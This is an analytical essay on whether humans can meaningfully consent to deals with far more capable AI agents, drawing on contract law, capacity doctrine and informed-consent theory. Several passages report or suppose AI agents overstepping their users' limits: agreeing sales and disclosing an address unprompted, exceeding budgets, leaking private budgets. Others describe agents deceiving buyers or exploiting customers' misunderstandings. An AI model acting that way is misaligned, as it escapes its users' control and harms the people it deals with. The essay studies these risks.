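# Can humans give meaningful consent to agreements with far more capable AI agents?

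## The parties to an agreement with an AI agent, and what consent does

By consenting, a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them, or takes on an obligation they would not otherwise have. Contract law and medical law both depend on consent, but in both it is sometimes invalid. Courts set aside bargains that one side won by threats, lies or abuse of trust, and a patient can sue a surgeon who kept quiet about a serious risk. Judges and legislatures developed these rules for dealings between people. AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions such as making offers, sending messages or paying, now haggle, buy and sell in ordinary consumer markets. Some of them know more and work faster than the people they deal with. Whether a person can meaningfully consent to an agreement with such an agent depends partly on what the agent can do and partly on what makes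 consent legally valid.

One car buyer used an AI agent from CarEdge, a US company whose software writes to dealers from an email address and phone number it creates for each buyer. According to 6abc's *AI agent helps negotiate car deals, saving buyers time and money*, the dealer quoted $37,356, the agent countered with $35,195 including all fees, and the final price was $35,800. The buyer took no part in the bargaining and never received a call or an email from the dealer. Fortune's *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle down* (2025) describes what looks like the same deal, for a Toyota RAV4, but gives the final price as $35,600. Both accounts rely on the company.

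### Four arrangements

A counterparty agent is an AI agent that acts for the other side in a deal, such as a firm's agent dealing with a person. Online shops have used simple ones for years. Nibble, a startup founded in 2020, sells retailers a chatbot that haggles with shoppers. Fortune (2024) reported that more than 200 sellers of jewellery, furniture and car parts had bought it by 2024. Shops like it because they can bargain with each buyer separately instead of offering everyone the same discount. Shoppers are also more likely to buy when they feel they have won a deal, even if the discount is small.

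A person can also use a personal agent, an AI agent that advises, negotiates or buys on their behalf, and it may end up dealing with a firm's agent. Chris Hudson, who manages a Subaru dealership in Salt Lake City, believes that his shop completed the first car sale of this kind, according to CDG News' *First publicly known agent-to-agent car deal goes down in Salt Lake City* (2026). Hudson estimates that such deals make up about half a percent of car sales. Deals between an AI agent and a human are much more common, and CarEdge alone had by then handled over 100,000 of them. Hudson had earlier had CarEdge's agent negotiate with his own sales staff without telling them, and two salespeople bargained with it for four hours without realising it was an AI.

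General-purpose personal agents reached the mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse for adults in September, promising that it could fill out forms and negotiate for its user (Winnipeg Free Press, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). OpenAI launched Dots the same month for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December, it opened Dots to its $20 tier and to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. A day later, Meta announced a device that people can buy through Muse itself (*Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse*, 2026), so the same software can shop for its user and sell its maker's products.

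In a third kind of arrangement, the AI only advises and the person signs. *Buying a car in the age of AI* (Johnson, 2026) describes a purchase in which the writer relied on AI as much as possible, and which he says he would otherwise have agonised over. In Motor1's *Volkswagen Saleswoman Gives Man Quote For New Car*, a customer finished a test drive and took the quote, but held off until he had asked ChatGPT. Such an agreement is legally ordinary because a person read and accepted the terms, even though the AI may have done most of the deciding.

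The remaining possibility is an AI system that contracts on its own behalf, with its own assets and obligations. No legal system yet treats an AI system as a party in this sense. A later section covers what would change if one did.

### Whom the agreement binds

In every arrangement now in use, a person or a company stands behind the AI agent, and the legal work lies in deciding when the agent's acts count as theirs. American law settled the basic point long before language models. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a template statute that every US state except New York has adopted, as the law firm Proskauer notes in Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Its section 14, which Minnesota's version reproduces in Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, has three rules:

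- Two electronic agents can form a contract between their users even if no individual knew of, or reviewed, what the agents did or the terms they reached.
- An electronic agent and an individual can form a contract, for instance when the individual does something they are free to refuse and have reason to know will make the agent complete the deal.
- The ordinary law that governs the contract determines its terms.

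The last rule matters most for consent. Section 14 removes the objection that no human looked at an automated contract, but it does not make a contract enforceable if a court would refuse to enforce the same contract between two humans.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took the same line for international trade. In July 2024 its member states adopted a model law, a text for countries to enact, to enable automation in international contracts, including the use of AI (UN Information Service, 2024). Under Article 7 of the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who is responsible for an automated system's action. If they have not, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome does not by itself undo that attribution. But under Article 8, as the Australian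 law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises it, users are not responsible for an action if they could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or ought to have known, that they could not. This rule would protect the dealer in a well-known prank the firm also recounts, in which a man got a General Motors dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new car for one dollar.

Less absurd mistakes are harder to judge. In September 2026 a YouTuber, Matt Robb, let Meta's AI agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. Robb says Muse agreed to a lowball price for a keyboard and gave the buyer his address (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*). The buyer arrived that evening, received an automatic "Yep I'm here!" while waiting, and left after about 20 minutes. Robb says he learned of the sale only after the buyer had turned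 up. A member of Meta's Muse team replied that in similar past reports the agent had followed direct instructions and asked for permission. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, points out that the screenshots don't show whether Muse overstepped a permission or used one it already had.

Under the Model Law's approach, Robb probably owed the buyer a keyboard at that price, because he was the one using the system and a low price for second-hand goods would not tell a buyer that anything had gone wrong. European civil law starts from the authority that the user gave the agent. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, explains that an act beyond the agent's mandate generally does not bind the user, who can then turn to the tool's provider. The exception is apparent authority, where the user's own conduct led the other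 side to believe that the agent had the power to act. Rida expects the EU's new digital identity wallets to help, because they could carry a certificate that lets a merchant confirm that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person. Without something like this, the keyboard's buyer cannot know what Robb told Muse.

Scholars disagree about why a contract made by an AI program should bind its user. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes two theories. Lauren Scholz would treat the software as a "constructive agent", borrowing the law of human agents without making the program a legal person. Oliver finds this needlessly complicated and argues that anyone who sets up an AI program to contract for them has made an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program reaches. An advantage of Oliver's theory is that courts need not ask what a program intended. But it infers a great deal from the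 user's switching on an assistant, and Scholz reasonably replies that vague instructions are not definite enough to count as a promise. Programs also sometimes exceed their instructions. In one experiment the firm describes, shopping agents paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget about a tenth of the time.

Attribution covers what an agent says as well as what it signs. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying his ticket, but the airline's terms did not allow retroactive refunds. Gilbert + Tobin report that the airline argued the chatbot had its own legal identity and should be responsible for what it told people. The Canadian tribunal rejected this argument, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered compensation.

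The leading case on knowledge, *Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's highest court in 2020, is less reassuring. A cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine had lost its feed of outside prices, so a trading program belonging to B2C2 fell back on a preset price. The platform was automatically selling off other traders' accounts, and those trades went through at that price. B2C2 received about 250 times as much bitcoin as it would have at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that any human trader would have seen the mistake and that the program's "knowledge" of it should count as B2C2's. The court disagreed. It reasoned that the programs were deterministic and did exactly what they were written to do, so the knowledge that mattered was that of the programmer, who had set the fallback price before any of this happened.

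That reasoning fits a program whose prices a person chose in advance, but not an agent built on a language model. Such an agent can read a customer's messages, detect that she has misunderstood a term, and proceed anyway without anyone at the firm knowing. If courts considered only what the humans knew, the firm could profit from her mistake and truthfully say it was unaware of it. Firms could gain more in this way as their agents became more capable.

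### What consent does

Even when rules of attribution establish that an act was yours, whether the law should hold you to the agreement depends on consent.

Consent changes what other people may do. With a patient's consent, an incision that would otherwise be an assault is treatment. In a contract, consent also gives each side new duties. Because it has these effects, lawyers and ethicists usually require four things before they treat it as valid. The person must have capacity, the legal ability to make the decision, which courts judge by whether the person can understand and weigh it. They must have the relevant information, and they must understand it. They must also choose voluntarily, without coercion or pressure so strong that the decision is no longer theirs.

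These conditions carry very different weight in contract law and medical law. In contract law, consent depends mostly on what a reasonable observer would take someone's words and conduct to mean. People who sign terms they have not read are usually bound by them, and private reservations don't change that, because the other side has to be able to rely on a signature. In medical law, consent depends on what the doctor told the particular patient and what she chose. A signed form is evidence of that conversation but cannot replace it. She may also change her mind at any point before the operation, while a buyer ordinarily may not once the contract exists.

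Automated contracts are possible because contract law looks at outward signs of agreement, so nobody has to find a mind inside the software. They still strain the law, however. In *Human Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Agency*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell (2025) observes that earlier law on electronic commerce had only to accept a new medium, because a person made the decision and an email carried it. In automated contracting, the decision happens at a distance from any human, while capacity, consent, error and fault all presuppose a human. She would still recognise such contracts, and also proposes a category in which the parties agree to limit the use of automated systems. For someone using a personal agent, consent comes earlier. A buyer who approves the final price has consented to that price, but one whose agent pays without asking has consented, at most, to a range of outcomes,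 and may have had only a vague idea of how wide it was.

When consent fails, an agreement is either void or voidable. A void agreement, such as a contract with a forged signature, never bound anyone. A voidable agreement binds until the wronged party chooses to cancel it. Most doctrines about pressure and deceit make a contract voidable, which respects the victim's choice, since someone tricked into buying a car may still prefer to keep it. But the victim has to notice the wrong and act, normally within a reasonable time. Someone tricked into selling a car may be unable to get it back if an innocent buyer has since bought it. Cancellation is therefore a poor remedy when victims don't detect the wrong. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees, and the people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage.

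### What there is to lose

How much a person can lose in a negotiation depends on their walk-away option, which is what they get if no deal is made, and on the surplus, which is the gain from a deal over both parties' walk-away options. The terms of the deal divide the surplus between the parties.

In the example of the car at $35,800, suppose the buyer could get the same model across town for $37,000 and the dealer's next customer would pay $35,000 (both figures are invented). The surplus is $2,000, of which the buyer gets $1,200 and the dealer $800. If the dealer instead used an AI agent that could work out the buyer's limit and hold firm at $36,900, her share would shrink to $100. She would still be better off than without the deal, she would understand the price, and nobody would have threatened her. All four conditions of consent would appear to hold, even though the dealer would get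 $1,900 of the $2,000 surplus.

A capability gap is a difference between two parties in knowledge, reasoning, speed or skill. It can produce results like this through information, power or persuasion. With an information gap, one side can learn the other's limit while hiding its own, or hide a fault in the car. In the shopping experiment that Gilbert + Tobin describe, buyers' agents routinely revealed their users' private budgets despite instructions not to. With a power gap, one side has worse options if it walks away. If the car across town has been sold and the buyer needs one by Monday, the dealer can charge far more without telling her anything false. With a persuasion gap, one side can change how the other judges her options. An agent that falsely convinces the buyer that the other dealer is unreliable might sell her the car for $37,500, which is $500 worse than walking away, and leave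 her pleased with the purchase.

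## Whether a gap in ability is enough to defeat consent

Better information, stronger bargaining power and skill at persuasion each give a capable agent its own route to a better deal. A sceptic could skip these details and argue that a large enough capability gap rules out consent from the start:

1. Consent is valid only if the person understands what they are agreeing to and controls their own decision.
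2. Against a far more capable party, nobody has that understanding or control.
3. Therefore nobody can validly consent to an agreement with a far more capable party.

The first premise is widely accepted, and writers on medical ethics have used something like it since the 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. But the conclusion is far too broad. Suppose an AI agent more capable than any human sells a passenger a bus ticket at the posted fare. She knows where the bus goes and what the ticket costs, and the agent's superior reasoning doesn't change that. She has to understand the agreement, which can be simple even when the other party is far more capable than she is.

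The sceptic therefore has to limit the claim to agreements whose terms or consequences are hard to judge. Even then, the claim conflicts with how courts decide who can consent.

### Capacity and the decision at hand

Courts judge capacity by the decision a person faces. In *Gibbons v. Wright* (1954), the High Court of Australia held that the mental capacity required depends on the transaction. Each party must be able to understand the general nature of what they are doing. For a written contract, it is enough that they could follow its general effect if someone explained it. A man with moderate dementia might therefore be able to buy a coat but not to mortgage his house, regardless of how intelligent the other party is.

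In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 spells out what deciding involves. Under section 3, in the part of the Act headed *Persons who lack capacity*, people are unable to make a decision if they cannot do any one of four things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain that information
- use or weigh it in reaching the decision
- communicate the decision by any means.

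The standard for understanding is fairly low. Someone who can follow an explanation in simple language or pictures counts as able to understand, and remembering it only briefly can be enough. The relevant information does, though, include the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding.

A capability gap seems most likely to interfere with a person's ability to weigh information. A person might understand each of an agent's twenty arguments for a pension product and still be unable to work out which of them matter. But McKendrick (2022) notes in *Incapacity*, a chapter of an English contract textbook, that section 2 of the Act also requires the inability to result from an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the person's mind or brain. A healthy adult whom an agent has out-argued has no such impairment. The Act also requires courts to presume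 capacity, and not to infer its absence merely from an unwise decision.

Another of its rules counts against the sceptic's conclusion. Nobody counts as unable to decide until others have taken all practicable steps to help them. The abilities that would let an agent exploit a customer would also let it explain a pension to her patiently, in her first language and at whatever level she needs. Some people who couldn't decide from a printed brochure could decide with that help.

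American law is similar. Under section 14 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of US contract law that courts often follow, people can take on only voidable duties until the day before their eighteenth birthday. Section 15 covers mental illness and defect, and Pennsylvania Fiduciary Litigation's *Capacity to Contract* (2008) describes its two tests. The cognitive test is whether the person understood the nature and consequences of the transaction. The volitional test is whether the person was unable to act reasonably in relation to it and the other party had reason to know of their condition. CALI's *Incapacity Defenses*, a teaching text for law students, makes clear that both tests require a mental illness or defect, so being much less able than the other side is not enough.

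The volitional test considers what the other party had reason to know, but nothing else about that party. In *Hart v O'Connor* (1985), the Privy Council, a court in London that then heard final appeals from New Zealand, made the other party's knowledge decisive in English law too. Jack O'Connor, aged 83, had agreed to sell farmland that he held as trustee of his father's estate. He was of unsound mind, but the buyer did not know this. O'Connor's solicitor had proposed the terms, and an independent valuer was to set the price. His relatives tried to undo the sale and lost. The court held that when a person of unsound mind appears sane, their contract must meet the same standards as any other.

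Lord Brightman, in a judgment that McKendrick reproduces at length, distinguishes two kinds of unfairness. Procedural unfairness concerns how a contract came about, as when one side abuses the other's trust. Contractual imbalance means that the terms favour one side. Imbalance alone does not justify cancellation, though an extreme case may suggest that something improper happened. Cancellation requires "victimisation", which can include passively accepting a benefit in unconscionable circumstances.

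The ruling rejected a New Zealand precedent that came closer to the sceptic's view. In *Archer v Cutler*, a woman with advanced dementia suggested selling her land for $15,000. Her neighbour, who did not know of her condition, thought $17,000 fairer and offered that. An informed seller would have expected at least $24,000. The judge found the bargain unfair for three reasons: the low price, her lack of independent advice and the difference in bargaining position caused by the parties' unequal mental capacities. The inequality in mental capacity therefore mattered, but only because dementia had left her unable to understand the bargain. Nothing in the case suggests that a healthy seller would have been in the same position just because the buyer was cleverer.

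*Hart* remains controversial. McKendrick objects that it requires infirm people to prove what someone else knew or ought to have known, and that it tempts judges to strain the evidence. In one case, Lady Ayres, who had senile dementia, sold paintings at home for a fraction of their value. The buyer denied knowing about her condition, but the judge inferred that he must have known. In Scotland, incapacity is enough by itself to defeat a contract. In North Carolina, under the jury instruction in the UNC School of Government's *Contracts*, a party who wants to enforce a contract with a person who lacked capacity must prove, among other things, that they neither knew nor had reason to know of the incapacity and took no unfair advantage.

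AI agents make this requirement harder to apply. That instruction defines "reason to know" by what a reasonable person would have noticed. An agent that has learned from millions of conversations may, after talking to a customer for an hour, detect signs of dementia that no salesperson would. If courts keep that standard, the firm can say it had no reason to know. The customer would then have to argue that the firm actually knew whatever its agent detected, which is difficult under the Singapore court's reasoning in *Quoine v B2C2*.

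### Expertise and control

Medicine provides an everyday counterexample to the sceptic's claim that a gap in ability is enough to defeat consent. Patients consent to operations by surgeons who know far more than they do, and usually go to surgeons because of that knowledge. A patient needs to understand what the surgeon proposes to do, why, and what could go wrong, but she doesn't need to be able to criticise the surgeon's technique.

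The analogy is imperfect because a surgeon owes duties to the patient, while a counterparty agent works for someone who gains when the other party pays more. Insurance is a closer comparison. Insurers employ actuaries who understand a customer's risks better than she does, and they profit from the difference between her premiums and her claims. Courts routinely enforce these contracts. The sceptic can fairly reply that courts tolerate a lot of poor consent for the sake of commerce, but this shifts the question from what the law treats as consent to what it should treat as consent. The answer to that depends on how much understanding consent requires.

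The sceptic also argues that people facing a far more capable party don't control their own decisions, but this confuses being able to control someone with actually doing so. A surgeon could get a frightened patient to sign almost anything by lying, but a patient who consents to an honest surgeon's proposal still consents freely. Similarly, a highly persuasive agent may only answer the customer's questions. The sceptic's best response is that nobody, including the customer, may be able to tell afterwards whether the agent controlled the decision. This is a serious problem of evidence, and it could justify making the firm prove how its agent behaved, but it doesn't show that the agent controlled every customer.

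### The comparison with children

A stronger argument for the sceptic compares adults with children. A ten-year-old who swaps his bicycle for a rare football sticker can undo the swap even if he knew exactly what he was giving up and what he was getting. If future agents outclass adults as thoroughly as adults outclass ten-year-olds, it seems inconsistent to protect the child but not the adult.

The protection is unusually broad. A minor can cancel most contracts, while the adult cannot. This holds even if the adult didn't know the minor's age, and McKendrick notes cases in which minors escaped contracts after lying about it. The main exception is for necessaries, meaning goods and services suited to the minor's circumstances and actual needs. The Irish Law Reform Commission's *Report on Minors' Contracts* (1985) gives examples of how courts have applied this exception. In an 1898 case, a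 racing bicycle that its owner occasionally used for transport could be a necessary, but in another case flying lessons for a law student were not.

Judges usually say the rule protects minors from their own bad judgement and from adults who would take advantage of them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court gave both reasons in *Kiefer v. Fred Howe Motors, Inc* (1968), when it let a married man under 21, then the age of majority, return a car. The court illustrated these reasons with the story of Jack, who trades his cow to a crafty old man for some beans. If the beans had been worthless, it said, it would have been only fair to give Jack back his cow. In *Byers v. Lemay Bank & Trust Company*, a Missouri court traced the protection of the young from "designing adults" to a case of 1292.

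The way courts apply the rule suggests that the capability gap in Jack's story is not the reason for it. If it were, the sceptic would have a good case. In the District of Columbia Court of Appeals' *Hurwitz v. Barr Ex Rel. Barr* (1963), a minor had paid $240 for a motor scooter, decided about a week later that it was defective and asked for his money back. The seller was also a minor and argued that the rule should therefore not apply, but the court disagreed and ordered a refund.

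The rule also doesn't depend on how mature a particular minor is. An old treatise on contracts, reproduced in Chest of Books' *Infants*, acknowledges that some people under 21 make better bargains than many people over it, but defends an arbitrary age limit as necessary to protect children effectively. A shrewd seventeen-year-old can therefore cancel a deal with a gullible adult, while a gullible nineteen-year-old has no equivalent right against a brilliant trader. If exposure to abler people justified the rule, we would expect the nineteen-year-old to have that right too. The better reading is that the law protects a group whose members are generally immature by any standard, and that the danger from adults helps explain why their immaturity matters.

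The sceptic could accept all this and still propose a similar rule that lets any adult cancel any agreement with a sufficiently capable agent. Such a rule could harm the people it protects by making others less willing to deal with them. Lord Mansfield wrote in 1765, in a passage that the Law Reform Commission quotes, that minors who could make no binding contracts would be "excluded from the society of the world". In 1908, a commentator on a tailor's failed claim against a student predicted that prudent shopkeepers would sell to minors only for cash. Children can live with these restrictions because their parents can contract for them and because childhood ends. An adult whom AI agents outmatch has no parent to contract for her, and the gap in ability may well widen as she gets older.

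The legal scholar Peter Birks, quoted by McKendrick, made a similar point about old age. He argued that minors do not need credit, but elderly people have to be able to deal with their own property, and they lose dignity as well as credit if nobody can rely on their word. History supports the concern about dignity. English common law generally denied married women the power to contract, which, together with the limits on people under 21, restricted the capacity of more than half the population in the nineteenth century. Parliament finished repealing the restrictions on women only in 1949. Scott, a legal scholar whose proposal Jotwell reviews, thinks that even the existing defence of mental incapacity harms disabled people. She would limit it to people whom a court had found incompetent and placed under full guardianship when they made the contract.

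The simplicity of the rule for minors is still worth copying. Preston and Crowther (2012), in *Minor Restrictions*, defend the rule partly on that ground. They criticise a 2011 restatement of American law under which a minor who cancels may have to pay for benefits received if the adult dealt in good faith and on reasonable terms. Proving bad faith requires evidence about motives, and the threat of an expensive lawsuit may frighten a minor into giving up. An adult in a dispute over what an AI agent knew or was trying to do would face a similar problem. Clear rules for particular kinds of deal could help her without treating her as a child.

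### Terms chosen because people misjudge them

Another objection to the ordinary test of capacity is that courts and legislatures set its threshold with human counterparties in mind. Someone who understands most of what she reads is reasonably safe when the other side drafts one contract for everybody, but she may be much less safe when an AI agent can look for the particular terms she misunderstands.

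As an invented example, suppose a customer correctly judges the value of 99 out of every 100 possible contract terms. A drafter who knows nothing about her and picks ten terms at random has about a 10% chance of including at least one that she misjudges, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096. An agent that can generate 10,000 possible terms will produce about 100 that she misjudges, and if it can also predict which ones, it can fill all ten places in the contract with them. Even if she were ten times more accurate, she would misjudge about ten of the 10,000, which is still enough to fill the contract.

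The arithmetic assumes that an agent can predict a person's mistakes, which is the hard part. Firms already make cruder predictions by testing prices and wording on large numbers of customers. A conversation gives an agent more information. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, observes that salespeople succeed by talking with customers to earn their trust and discover their reservations, and expects AI agents to do the same. He warns about where the technology may lead but doesn't test what agents can do, so his chapter doesn't settle how accurately an agent could predict one person's mistakes.

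Still, the example shows a limit of capacity law. The customer passes every part of the Mental Capacity Act test but loses on every term. The problem is how the agent chose those terms. Calling her incapable would misdescribe it, since she would have done perfectly well with a seller who had not searched for her mistakes. Lord Brightman's idea of victimisation might cover this if someone at the firm had intended it. It is less clear what a court would do if the firm had only trained its agent to increase profit and the agent had learned to search for mistakes without being told to.

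### How much a person must understand

The argument so far assumes that valid consent requires understanding. How much is disputed, and the sceptic's argument is only as strong as the case for the standard it assumes.

Faden and Beauchamp (1986) set out the best-known demanding standard in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*. They define informed consent as autonomous authorisation, in which a patient intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and in substantial absence of control by others. Someone who authorises an act takes on some responsibility for it and gives another person the right to carry it out, and she must understand that she is doing so. Merely going along with an act does not authorise it. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not given permission for it, and Faden and Beauchamp think many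 patients submit to their doctors in much the same way.

Faden and Beauchamp distinguish autonomous authorisation from effective consent, which only has to satisfy an institution's rules. They imagine Carol, a well-informed 19-year-old who donates a kidney to her twin sister in a state where the legal age for consenting to surgery is 21. She has autonomously authorised the operation, but her consent is not legally effective. The reverse is more common online, where someone who clicks "I agree" under forty pages of terms may be bound by them without having authorised most of what they contain.

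This standard requires substantial but not perfect understanding, which the person can acquire from any source. A doctor who becomes a patient may need no explanation. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022), a proposal for AI systems that reason about consent, sets a stricter standard. Its nine criteria include that the person's beliefs are true and complete and that the other party does not subjugate the person. If a court applied the criterion about beliefs literally, hardly any consumer contract would pass, with or without AI.

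Even the more modest standard has awkward results. Dougherty points out in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* that patients and research volunteers regularly misunderstand basic facts that doctors have told them. Bromwich argues that if valid consent requires people to understand what researchers disclose, many medical trials that seem unobjectionable were unethical. Bromwich takes this as a reason to doubt the standard, though one could instead accept the conclusion.

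*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich 2018) proposes a less demanding standard for what a person must understand to give consent. She needs to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. The last requirement means that both parties must share an understanding of how their rights and duties towards each other will change. For example, a patient who agrees to let a doctor draw her blood permits the doctor to put a hypodermic needle into her arm and remove blood. If she thinks "draw" means "sketch", because she believes the doctor is an amateur artist who wants to sketch her bodily fluids, she has not given that permission.

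Millum and Bromwich test the idea with two examples. Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer, joins an early trial of a vaccine after his oncologist explains the risks. A week later he is surprised to hear that the trial has risks, because he assumed that a doctor would only offer him something safe. Under the three conditions, his mistake about safety does not by itself invalidate his consent, since he and the oncologist agreed about what she would do to him. Vincent agrees to a muscle biopsy while picturing the small needle used for a blood test. The actual needle is so wide that he would have refused if he had looked at it. Millum and Bromwich deny that people need to have the same picture in mind, because communication would then be nearly impossible. They look instead to what the word "needle" covers in that setting, which includes medical needles but not gramophone needles.

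On their account, a person can meet the three conditions while knowing much less than the other side, which seems to count against the sceptic. But the account is more demanding for contracts than for medicine. The risks of a vaccine are consequences of an act that the patient permits, and a shared understanding of the act need not include them. The terms of a contract, by contrast, are themselves the changes in the parties' rights and duties. A borrower who doesn't know that her lender may double the interest rate has misunderstood the permission she is giving. So although Miguel needs to understand little, someone facing sixty pages of terms could need to understand a great deal, unless the parties can take the ordinary terms for granted.

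### Fair dealing in place of understanding

Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, focus on the transaction between the two sides rather than on the person consenting. They argue that consent can bind someone who understood little, as long as the other party treated them fairly and responded reasonably to what they said and did. They object that the autonomous authorisation model denies researchers fair notice of when they may rely on a volunteer's consent, and threatens to remove any reasonable limit on researchers' responsibility for making sure that people understand. Contract law can also protect a party who relies on a signature, and *Hart v O'Connor* protected an innocent buyer even though the seller lacked capacity.

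People who work on research ethics disagree about this view. In PRIM&R's *Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*, the director of a US research-ethics organisation calls the paper brilliant but says she is not sure she agrees with it.

One objection is that one party's fair conduct cannot make up for what is missing from the other's consent. Millum and Bromwich say that Vincent's doctor plausibly did nothing wrong if she had no reason to suspect his mistake, but they treat the validity of his consent as a separate matter. Similarly, if a customer never understood that she was pledging her house as security, the lender's fair conduct does not explain why she should lose it.

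The reply is that someone has to bear the loss from an honest misunderstanding, and that people could rarely rely on each other if every private mistake undid a deal. The customer was best placed to know what she had not understood, and the lender had done all one could reasonably ask. This seems right for many dealings between people, especially when the lender has already acted on the agreement.

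The reply assumes that the other party could not have found the mistake with reasonable effort, so it is much weaker when the lender uses a very capable agent. A bank clerk with a queue of customers cannot test each one's grasp of a mortgage, but an agent that can hold thousands of conversations at once might do so easily. If the agent detects a misunderstanding, the lender can no longer call the mistake private. A capability gap therefore need not be neutral on the fair-transaction view, because fair treatment can require more as an agent gets better at noticing and correcting confusion.

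### One insurance policy, several answers

Suppose a competent adult tells an insurer's AI agent that she is worried about the old pipes in her house. The agent offers a home insurance policy for £40 a month, with sixty pages of terms it has assembled for her. She accepts, believing the policy covers damage from leaks. But one clause excludes gradual leaks, the kind old pipes tend to produce.

If the sceptic is right that she cannot validly consent at all, the policy is worthless to her too, because after a fire the insurer could say that there had never been a contract. If only she could void the policy, the insurer could not do this. But under the usual American rule for minors, she could then pay for a year, claim if there was a fire, and otherwise cancel and ask for her money back, and no insurer could afford to sell policies on those terms.

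Under Faden and Beauchamp's standard, the answer depends on whether her understanding was substantial. She knew that she was insuring her house and what it would cost, but she was wrong about the risk that led her to buy. That is a good reason to say she did not authorise this policy. The case would be different if she had knowingly accepted whatever standard terms the insurer used, because the standard leaves room for broad permissions. Faden and Beauchamp allow a patient to hand every treatment decision to a doctor, for example. But accepting an insurer's terms unread is riskier than trusting a doctor, and harder to defend when an agent has chosen those terms for her individually.

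Millum and Bromwich's account focuses on what the two sides communicated. The two sides agreed on the price, the house and cover against fire. They did not share an understanding about leaks, because she had mentioned her pipes and never learned from the conversation that the policy excluded them. Her consent seems valid for most of the policy but doubtful for that exclusion. A routine exclusion for war damage would probably stand even if she had never read it, because people expect home insurance to contain exclusions of that kind.

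On the fair-transaction view, whether the exclusion binds her depends on what the agent did. If it told her plainly that the policy did not cover gradual leaks, and she said she understood, the exclusion binds her even if she had stopped listening. If it recognised from her questions that she thought her pipes were covered and sold her the policy anyway, the insurer cannot fairly rely on the exclusion, even though she had full capacity to agree to it.

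## Information: what the better-informed side must disclose

On the fair-transaction view, the insurer's right to rely on its exclusion for leaks depended on what its agent had told the customer. Contract law usually lets people keep what they know to themselves while negotiating, but medical law requires doctors to volunteer the important facts unless an exception applies.

### Silence in contract law

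The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). On the evening of 18 February 1815, Hector Organ was bargaining in New Orleans over 111 hogsheads of tobacco with Francis Girault, a partner in the trading firm Laidlaw & Co. A British blockade of the port was keeping tobacco cheap. That night three men came ashore from the British fleet with news that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty. The brother of one of these men, who was due a third of the profits on Organ's purchase, told Organ. Soon after sunrise Organ called on Girault, who had not heard the news. Girault asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. Nobody produced evidence that Organ answered falsely, and Laidlaw's lawyer said that he had kept quiet. Organ and Girault agreed on a price of $7,544.69. The news then raised the tobacco's value by 30 to 50 percent. Organ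 sued, saying that the firm had taken the tobacco back by force.

In a short opinion, Chief Justice Marshall held that Organ did not have to pass on the news, because a rule requiring him to would be hard to limit when both sides had equal access to the information. But each party had to avoid any words or conduct "tending to impose upon the other". The trial judge had instructed the jury to find for Organ, so the Supreme Court overturned the judgment in his favor and sent the case back for a jury to decide whether he had misled Girault.

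His lawyer had mocked the other side for wanting a "romantic equality". He argued that two parties never know exactly the same facts or draw the same inferences from them. This is still a good practical argument for letting parties stay silent about what they know, although he was thinking of merchants whose inferences differed only a little.

The right to stay silent doesn't extend to misleading people. A party can cancel a contract if a false statement of fact led them to make it, provided the statement was fraudulent or material and they were justified in relying on it. The same applies to half-truths, which *Common-Law Disclosure Duties and the Sin of Omission* (Krawiec and Zeiler, 2005) describes as technically accurate statements that mislead because of what they leave out. Hiding the facts can also be fraud. In an 1881 Virginia case, the defendants had blocked the entrance to a valuable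 cavern and told the plaintiffs it was "nothing but a mud-hole".

Sometimes silence alone is enough. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts § 161* (1981), failing to disclose a fact counts as asserting that the fact does not exist in four situations:

- The party knows that something they said earlier will mislead unless they correct or complete it.
- They know that the other side is mistaken about a basic assumption behind the deal, and staying silent would fall short of good faith and reasonable standards of fair dealing.
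- They know that the other side is mistaken about what a written agreement contains or does.
- A relationship of trust entitles the other side to know.

The rule on written agreements fits the insurance customer's case well. If the agent could tell from her questions that she thought the policy covered leaks, staying silent would amount to telling her that it did. But section 161 depends on what a party knows, except where there is a relationship of trust, and the insurer could argue, as in *Quoine v B2C2*, that no human at the company knew of her mistake. English law helps her less. *Culpable Silence* (1998) quotes the legal scholar Fabre-Magnan, who describes it as "traditionally hostile" to duties of disclosure.

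### Knowledge that costs almost nothing

Kronman's *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978) gave the best-known economic defence of silence. As Krawiec and Zeiler explain it, he distinguished between deliberately and casually acquired knowledge. A person acquires knowledge deliberately if they incur a cost that they would not have incurred without the prospect of learning something of that kind. A businessman who overhears a tip on a bus acquires it casually, because he would have paid the fare anyway.

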